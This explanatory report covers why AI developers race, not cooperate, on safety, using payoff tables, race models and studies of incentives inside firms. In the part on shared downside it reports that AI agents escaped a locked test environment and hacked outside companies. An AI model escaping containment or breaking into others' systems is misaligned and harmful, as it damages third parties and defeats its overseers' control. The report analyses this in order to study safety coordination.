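# Why firms, research institutions and international organisations compete instead of cooperating on AI safety

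## What cooperation on AI safety means and who would have to cooperate

Cooperation on AI safety means that the organisations building advanced AI take precautions that each would prefer everyone to take, while still competing in other ways. The precautions include testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing it against misuse, and holding back its release when the test results are bad. A few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, make most of these decisions. In late 2026 the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Chinese companies such as Alibaba are catching up.

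Many people in these companies say they want to go more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Yet the companies continue to compete. OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta each released new models in the weeks before the staff statement, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The signatories explained that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Competitive pressure here means the expected loss of money, rank, staff or influence from moving more slowly than a rival.

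### Cooperating without ceasing to compete

This report takes its definition of cooperation from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI (2019). A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it lets its investment fall below that level. Responsible development means testing systems for safety and security, studying their likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Investment is acceptable if most people would tolerate the remaining risk and accept the evidence for it. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". Two firms can therefore compete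 on price and for customers and researchers while still cooperating in this sense.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. It goes beyond the 2019 definition, because a firm could take every precaution in that definition and still advance capabilities as fast as its tests allowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress as well as on common safety standards. He conceded that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. One obvious obstacle is antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that suppress competition.

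Precautions take time and money. A developer may have to collect better data, run long tests and do original research before it can vouch for a system, and a rival that skips this work may reach customers first. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and buyers penalise drug companies for their failures. Those checks are weaker for AI. Buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who neither made nor bought the system. The argument depends on there being an advantage to coming first. Late entrants sometimes do better, because they can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in those cases developers have less reason to cut precautions.

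### Two payoff tables

When the reward for speed is large enough, developers face a collective action problem, in which each party's own incentives lead to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. In both, firms A and B each choose either to be cautious or to rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A payoff covers everything the firm cares about, including its share of the harm from any disaster.

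The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A expects B to be cautious. A's payoff is then 3 for caution and 4 for rushing. If A expects B to rush, its payoff is 1 for caution and 2 for rushing. Rushing is better by 1 whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 2, when both could have had 3 by being cautious. Rushing is still better by 1 if A is unsure what B will do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and rushing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p.

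In the assurance game the lone rusher gets less than it would have got from joint caution:

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability A gives to B being cautious, caution has an expected value of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and rushing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is one half, so A does better by being cautious if p is higher and by rushing if p is lower. A may therefore rush without any wish to exploit B, and two firms that each fear the other will rush can stay stuck at 2 each.

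The 50% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If being the only cautious firm were ruinous, say −7 instead of 1, A would have to be 90% sure that B would be cautious before caution became the better choice.

Trust can solve the assurance game but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, an inspection or a believable promise can raise p above the threshold, and then neither firm has a reason to rush. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is certain of its rival's caution still gains a point by rushing, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of more than one point on any firm that rushes would change them. Repetition sometimes would too, because the prospect of retaliation makes rushing less attractive when the same firms meet repeatedly, and the game can come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues observed that rapid AI progress weakens this remedy by making the contest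 more like a single round.

It is not obvious whether the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game describes AI. In both, a firm that is cautious alone does worst. They differ in whether a firm would still rush if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, and public statements seldom address that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the first label because any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat, which is true in both games. Some employees talk as if the problem were a lack of assurance. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. In a separate 2026 letter about military uses of AI, staff at Google and OpenAI argued that government pressure could divide the companies only while none of them knew where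 the others stood, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The same firms may also be in different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for assessing AI safety risks, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The game also depends on the players' beliefs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states and found that near-equal rivals who fear defeat more than catastrophe will race, but that greater expected harm from losing control of AI can turn their rivalry into a problem of trust.

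Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They began with a prisoner's dilemma, then lowered the payoff for a mutual race, to reflect its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Racing alone then had the same payoff as mutual restraint. With these payoffs, racing still never does worse than holding back, so their case depends heavily on the further claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

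### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues drew five factors from the general form of the calculation above. Caution is rational for a firm when

p × (payoff if both are cautious) + (1 − p) × (payoff if it alone is cautious)

exceeds

p × (payoff if it alone rushes) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both rush).

There are five quantities in the comparison, and each factor moves one of them.

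High trust raises p. Amodei's plan would try to increase trust by placing embedded evaluators in every frontier developer. These evaluators would belong to an outside body, such as the non-profit METR, and have access like an employee's. They would report on safety practice, so rivals would no longer have to rely on a company's own claims.

Shared upside means that developers gain more when all of them are cautious. If hospitals bought diagnostic AI only from an industry with a clean record, developers would sell more when all of them were careful. Low exposure means that a firm loses less by being cautious when its competitors are not. A law that kept untested models off a market would stop a careful developer from losing customers there to a hasty one. OpenAI compared this to electronics, where manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so they had little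 to fear from a competitor that kept using it.

Low advantage means that a firm gains less by rushing alone. Cheap, fast safety tests that every developer can use would reduce this gain, because skipping them would save little time. Shared downside means that firms do worse when they all rush, or that they realise how badly they would already do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened at its own company.

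Small changes in payoffs can matter a good deal. In the assurance game above, adding one point for joint caution, or taking one point from rushing alone, cuts the confidence a firm needs in its rival's caution from a half to a third. Increasing the shared downside can backfire, however. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a mutual rush became worse than being the only cautious firm, while rushing alone remained the best result. Each firm would then choose caution if it were certain its rival would rush, but would rush if it were certain its rival would be cautious. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and more trust makes cooperation less attractive in it.

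Askell and colleagues derived four strategies from the five factors. Developers and others can correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far their interests conflict. They can work together on shared research problems, such as safety benchmarks and defences against misuse. They can open more of their work to oversight, which should help most where the obstacle is mistrust. They can also reward high standards through public praise, purchasing decisions, law or early access to new computing hardware. Rewards, along with penalties, are needed in a true prisoner's dilemma.

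Real cases are more complicated than a two-by-two table. Companies can be more or less careful, they may neglect safety without deciding to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a formal model of two firms, that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can temporarily hide its newest capabilities.

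### Who the players are

So far each firm has been a single player. In practice the decisions fall to people at four levels.

A person or team inside an organisation competes for promotion, credit and computing power. A firm or research institution, such as a university or a non-profit laboratory, competes for money, staff and reputation. A state competes for wealth and military strength, and Axios reported that US developers and policymakers fear China would take the lead in AI if the US slowed down alone. An international organisation, which states create for a common purpose, depends on its member governments for its powers and may have to compete with other bodies for members and money. Amodei's plan covers some of these levels, moving from a commitment by one company to coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments. Cooperation at one level does not guarantee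 cooperation at the next, since two chief executives may trust each other but answer to governments that do not.

An organisation also has no single set of preferences to enter in a payoff table. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) traces this point to Richard Cyert and James March, who argued in 1963 that individuals have goals but groups do not. They saw the firm as a political coalition whose members keep disagreeing. A manager cannot simply direct such a coalition and has to hold it together partly with promises about policy, as a dean might win over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields. An AI company must also hold together its stakeholders, the investors, employees, customers and governments that have an interest in it and some power over it. One of its researchers may worry most about an accident, and an investor about losing a market.

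The same politics also affects the information a company uses. March and Cyert expected people to slant what they report when a decision depends on it. If they were right, a company's estimate of p may also be slanted, because the staff who produce it may get bigger budgets when a rival seems close behind.

The July statement gives some idea of how divided, or at least varied, opinion within a company can be. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's count, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. The percentages rely on LinkedIn headcounts, and people who had not signed by then may not have been asked. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some people with real authority also want a slower pace.

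There are five views on the main obstacle to cooperation. One is that rivalry forces firms to lower safety, because a company that keeps its precautions loses ground to one that drops them. Another is that the pressure comes from how firms and research institutions pay, promote and fund people. A more hopeful view is that competition can raise safety standards when customers, staff or regulators favour the safer developer. Some critics think agreements among the leading firms are the greater danger, because they could shelter those firms from competitors in the name of safety. The last view is that only public authority can end the race, although states and the bodies they create also compete.

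## The view that rivalry between firms forces safety down

On this view, a developer can neglect safety even if it cares a great deal about it, because a careful company risks losing to a less careful competitor. The case for this view rests largely on mathematical models of races. Unlike the payoff tables in the previous section, these models show how the danger changes with the number of competitors, the size of the prize and what the competitors know about each other.

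### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking.
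- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level matters afterwards. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. A rival's success is as good for a team as its own when e = 0, and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

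In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it expects to gain εse/µ. Against this, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it expects to lose ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at

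s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). These choices are an equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. Reducing hostility between teams also lowers the risk. Cutting e to 0.5 eliminates the chance of disaster for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

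A higher µ also makes the race safer. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and in equilibrium they take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from this that teams could lower n by merging, and lower e by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Little can be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the same model to firms and examined another remedy, a promise to share extraordinary AI profits widely. Such a promise should also lower e, because losing matters less if the winner shares.

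### Knowing a rival's capabilities and knowing its precautions

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and more dangerous when they know their own or each other's.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

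The formulas for the three cases are as follows, where x is a team's own capability. Safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability only | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] |

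With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The general pattern has exceptions. When both µ and e are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both variables at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. More teams can also make the race slightly safer when knowledge is private and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

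These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the calls for transparency in the previous section, such as Amodei's proposal to place embedded evaluators in every frontier developer. The information in the model is about capability, meaning who is ahead and by how much, whereas embedded evaluators would report mainly on precautions, such as which tests a company ran and whether it acted on the results. Knowing a rival's precautions cannot help in the model, because the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. In practice, a firm that can see its rival's precautions can make its own caution conditional on them.

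In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. If they find out slowly, they may race for ever, and disaster is then certain. However, finding out faster is not always better, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

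The distinction between capability and precautions does not settle every case, because pacing limits capability itself. Rivals cannot check whether a developer is keeping to such a limit without learning something about how capable its models are. Fudenberg and Koh found in their other paper that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. As a compromise, an outside evaluator could confirm that a developer is within an agreed limit without publishing how close it is.

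Sharing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. Gan acknowledged that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

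### When regulation helps

A race only sometimes sets private interests against the common interest. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies when this happens, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. In the basic model, two teams race through many rounds towards a large final prize. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves v times as fast. A team that always skips them loses everything with probability r.

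Suppose first that the prize is close and is worth much more than anything the teams earn on the way. If both teams are safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they share it too, and they reach it v times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Joint safety is better for them when v(1 − r) is less than 1, which means

r > 1 − 1/v

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this in order to spread. Consider a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by v(1 − r). Safety pays better on average only when 3v(1 − r) is less than 1, or

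r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger to a reckless team is great enough that teams become careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, teams do better on average by taking the risk, so forcing them to be safe would lower welfare as Han and colleagues measured it.

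They measured the developers' average payoff. If a failure also harmed the public, safety would be worth enforcing at lower levels of risk. The range in which regulation helps also grows with the number of teams. A large group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins, so the range in which teams become careful on their own disappears.

The results change if the final prize is far away, because regular earnings then matter more than finishing first. Careful teams then tend to do well unless the risk of a setback and the chance of detection are both low. Han and colleagues found that teams in a long race can even be more careful than is good for them, in which case regulators should encourage them to take more risks. A regulator would therefore need to know both how close the prize is and how dangerous it is to hurry.

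These things are hard to know about a new technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule that does not require regulators to know them. Before the race, teams can agree with each other to be safe. A team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty that slows it down, while a team that declines to make the agreement can take risks openly. The other team or an outside institution can impose the penalty. In their simulations of short races, this rule led to good outcomes at all three levels of risk, whereas punishing every unsafe team did harm where risk-taking was beneficial.

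Han and colleagues called these commitments voluntary because no team has to make one, but they are binding once made. Most voluntary commitments by AI companies carry no penalty for breaking them, so we can learn little about them from this result. The players were also simulated, though *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later tested a similar race with human players.

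### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race even when they expect achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off, whereas Han and colleagues' reckless teams hope to gain from the race. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to end in catastrophe.

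In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so if others are racing it might as well try to win.

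This example uses invented numbers and does not come from their paper. Two firms decide whether to race for a prize worth 10. In a catastrophe, everyone would lose 100 and nobody would win the prize. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one firm races and 12% if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

| | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −7.6, −7.6 |

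If A races alone, it has a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 9 − 10 = −1. B's expected payoff is −10, because it faces the same danger but cannot win the prize. If both race, each has a 12% chance of losing 100 and a 44% chance of winning 10 (half of the remaining 88%), so each has an expected payoff of 4.4 − 12 = −7.6.

A does best by matching B's choice. If B races, A's expected payoff is −7.6 if it races too and −10 if it stays out. If B stays out, A's expected payoff is −1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't. "Nobody races" and "both race" are therefore both stable, as in the assurance game. Once both firms are racing, a firm that stopped on its own would expect to lose another 2.4. A would prefer to stay out only if it were at least about 71% sure that B would do the same.

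The second firm joins because it adds little to a danger that already exists. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points and gives the firm a 44% chance of the prize. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 15%, joining would be worth −10.75 and the firm would stay out. If instead the prize were 12, racing alone would be worth 0.8, and each firm would race even if it were sure that its rival would not. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would no longer be enough to stop the race.

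*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a racer suffers equally from a catastrophe whether the racer or its rival causes it. The harm then cancels out of the racer's decision, so increasing it does not deter anyone. This would weaken the hope that firms will slow down once they understand how bad the outcome could be.

Two leading executives have talked as if they were in the version with a prize of 10. Fudenberg and Koh reported that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggested that companies spending billions on AI ask for regulation because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure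 on each company to give up safety to keep pace.

### Ways to slow the race

If rivalry reduces safety, having fewer competing firms could help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances, because firms in a less crowded market spend a larger share of their resources on safety. Dziuda acknowledged that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, but argued that it can be harmful when the reward for being first is enormous.

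A single firm may also be able to slow the others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival that doubts the commitment has no reason to respond. In Gan's model, however, when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit comes from a rule that binds everyone.

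Gan compared racing with cooperation in a model of three laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all follow the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that laboratories would choose to race at that speed, so the results are not forecasts.

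In this model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the starting level, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Limiting speed would reduce it much more. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan expected it to do little to slow them because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast they advance.

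Gan also tried to measure how much of the extra danger comes from rivalry. Even without a contest for the prize, laboratories would go too fast, because each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. The two causes interact, so the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Gan averaged the two orders and attributed 65% of the gap between racing and coordination to the contest if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. In the second case, the other 56% would come from the risk that laboratories impose on each other.

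Governments might try to slow the race by limiting computing power, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. In that case, taking resources away would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger instead. Dziuda therefore suggested that governments limit the number of competitors and then help those that remain to pay for safety.

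The same paper suggests a possible role for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and could encourage private firms to be more cautious. It would have to stay cautious itself, since another fast competitor would add to the problem.

### What the results depend on

Nearly all these models give a very large reward to whoever comes first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all contest or an arms race, but that AI development does not have to follow that pattern. As noted earlier, the pressure to cut precautions is weaker where coming first brings little advantage.

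In these models, safety work also sets a team back in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every unit of safety takes a unit off a team's score, and in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, money spent on safety is not available for speed. This assumption is realistic for a long test that delays a release, but less so for work that also makes a product more reliable, which a firm might want to do anyway.

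A firm's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster would be equally bad for every team, and the negative-value race depends on a firm being unable to escape the harm by staying out. A firm would have more reason to be careful if it suffered most of the harm from an accident it caused, but that would not always be enough. In Han and colleagues' basic model, only the reckless team suffers the setback, yet at some levels of risk recklessness still spreads against the teams' common interest.

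Rivalry can make firms deploy AI too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy a risky AI system too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait, to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a firm gains more from being first or from watching its rivals.

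All these models also treat a firm as a single player, which leaves out the researchers, managers and investors who may each have their own reasons to hurry.

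## The view that the pressure arises inside firms and research institutions

A company can rush even when its chief executive wants caution. The people who train its models, schedule its launches and own its shares have careers and money at stake, and many of them gain from speed whatever rivals do. If these internal pressures are strong, an agreement between chief executives would slow the industry less than race models predict, because each company would still have to change what it rewards.

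### Launches, deadlines and computing power

Launches are easier to reward than precautions. A manager can list a launch and its user numbers in a promotion file, but an accident that never happened gives them nothing to list. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest.

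A manager's interests can differ from the company's. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of extra testing would remove a 5% chance of a serious incident. The delay would cost the company 6 and the incident would cost it 200, so testing avoids an expected loss of 10 and is worth doing. The manager would lose 4 in bonus and promotion prospects from the delay and 20 from the incident, so skipping the test saves them 4 and adds an expected loss of 1. They would prefer to test only if they stood to lose more than 80 from the incident, and they may have changed jobs by the time it happens.

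Deadlines can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. Much safety testing has to wait until late in a project because testers need something close to the finished model. If a company plans eight weeks of training and four of testing before an announced launch, and training overruns by three weeks, the testers get one week unless the company postpones the launch.

Teams also compete for computing power. Safety experiments use computing power that the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve paying customers, and the training and product teams can promise revenue in return. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had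 taken second place to products. Leike was a party to the dispute, but his account fits what one would expect when a safety team competes with teams that earn money.

### Shares, investors and rival employers

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so slower growth costs employees money as well as investors. A standard formula gives the value of a company whose profits grow at a constant rate:

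value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the annual return that investors require and g is the growth rate. If r is 12% and g is 8%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower their estimate of g to 6%, it is worth about 17 times next year's profit, a third less. An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $1 million, even if the company had lost no sales. No AI company grows this evenly, but the price of any fast-growing company depends heavily on expected growth.

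In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing. A company in this position cannot easily choose to grow slowly for a year, because its investors bought shares at a price that assumes growth and it needs that growth to pay its suppliers.

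Owning shares can also encourage employees to be cautious, since a disaster would reduce the shares' value. But an employee cannot lose more than the shares are worth, however much harm the company does to other people, and one who sells before a disaster may lose nothing. Several developers have adopted unusual ownership rules partly to resist pressure from investors.

Leaders also risk losing staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A leader who pauses a project may lose the people who wanted to build it, and they will take what they know to a company that may be less careful. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. Loyalty to him and a pending share sale may explain the threat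 better than any dislike of caution, but the threat gave employees the power to overturn a decision that the board was legally entitled to make. Staff who prefer to work for a careful company can use the same power in favour of safety.

### Why concerns go unspoken

People under these pressures may stop seeing a decision as a moral one, without necessarily deciding that safety is unimportant. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study behaviour in organisations, called this ethical fading in 2004. In their earlier experiments, reported in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), volunteers played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. Those who faced a weak penalty for cheating cooperated less than those who faced none, because the penalty led them to treat the choice as a business decision. Strong penalties worked better than weak ones. The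 industry was imaginary, but the result is a reason to doubt that a small fine for breaking an agreement between rivals is always better than none.

Other staff see the problem but keep quiet because they expect speaking up to be useless or risky. This is called organisational silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that most had kept a concern from a superior, often because they feared that others would think badly of them. AI companies have sometimes added a financial reason. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms.

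Responsible-AI staff, whose job is to find and reduce the harm that AI products could do, have described similar obstacles in interviews. The 26 practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described unclear accountability and incentives that worked against them, in companies that mostly acted only after outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk.

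People who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated, and few of the interviewees built frontier models. The studies are better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how common they are.

### Four companies compared

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, drew on this research to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Ethics suppression means that a company has formal ethical oversight but that it has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, because the company's commitment may be sincere. Frimpong set out five mechanisms:

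- **Reduced escalation capacity:** ethics staff can give advice but cannot challenge or change a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for review, which turns into a formality.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** commercial incentives lead the company to put speed and technical progress first.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineers, lawyers, policy staff and product managers share responsibility, so it is unclear who has to act.
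- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company publicises its principles and committees but gives them little say over what it builds.

Google was the clearest case of fragmentation. It had published AI principles in 2018 and spread ethical oversight across many units, which made the oversight more visible but disputes harder to settle. Frimpong pointed to Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and to its later cuts and reorganisations. At OpenAI, the success of ChatGPT raised investors' expectations, and Frimpong found that urgency left less room for delay or dissent. Meta tended to deal with problems after deployment instead of during development. Microsoft had a formal review system before the generative AI boom, and Frimpong found less visible conflict there.

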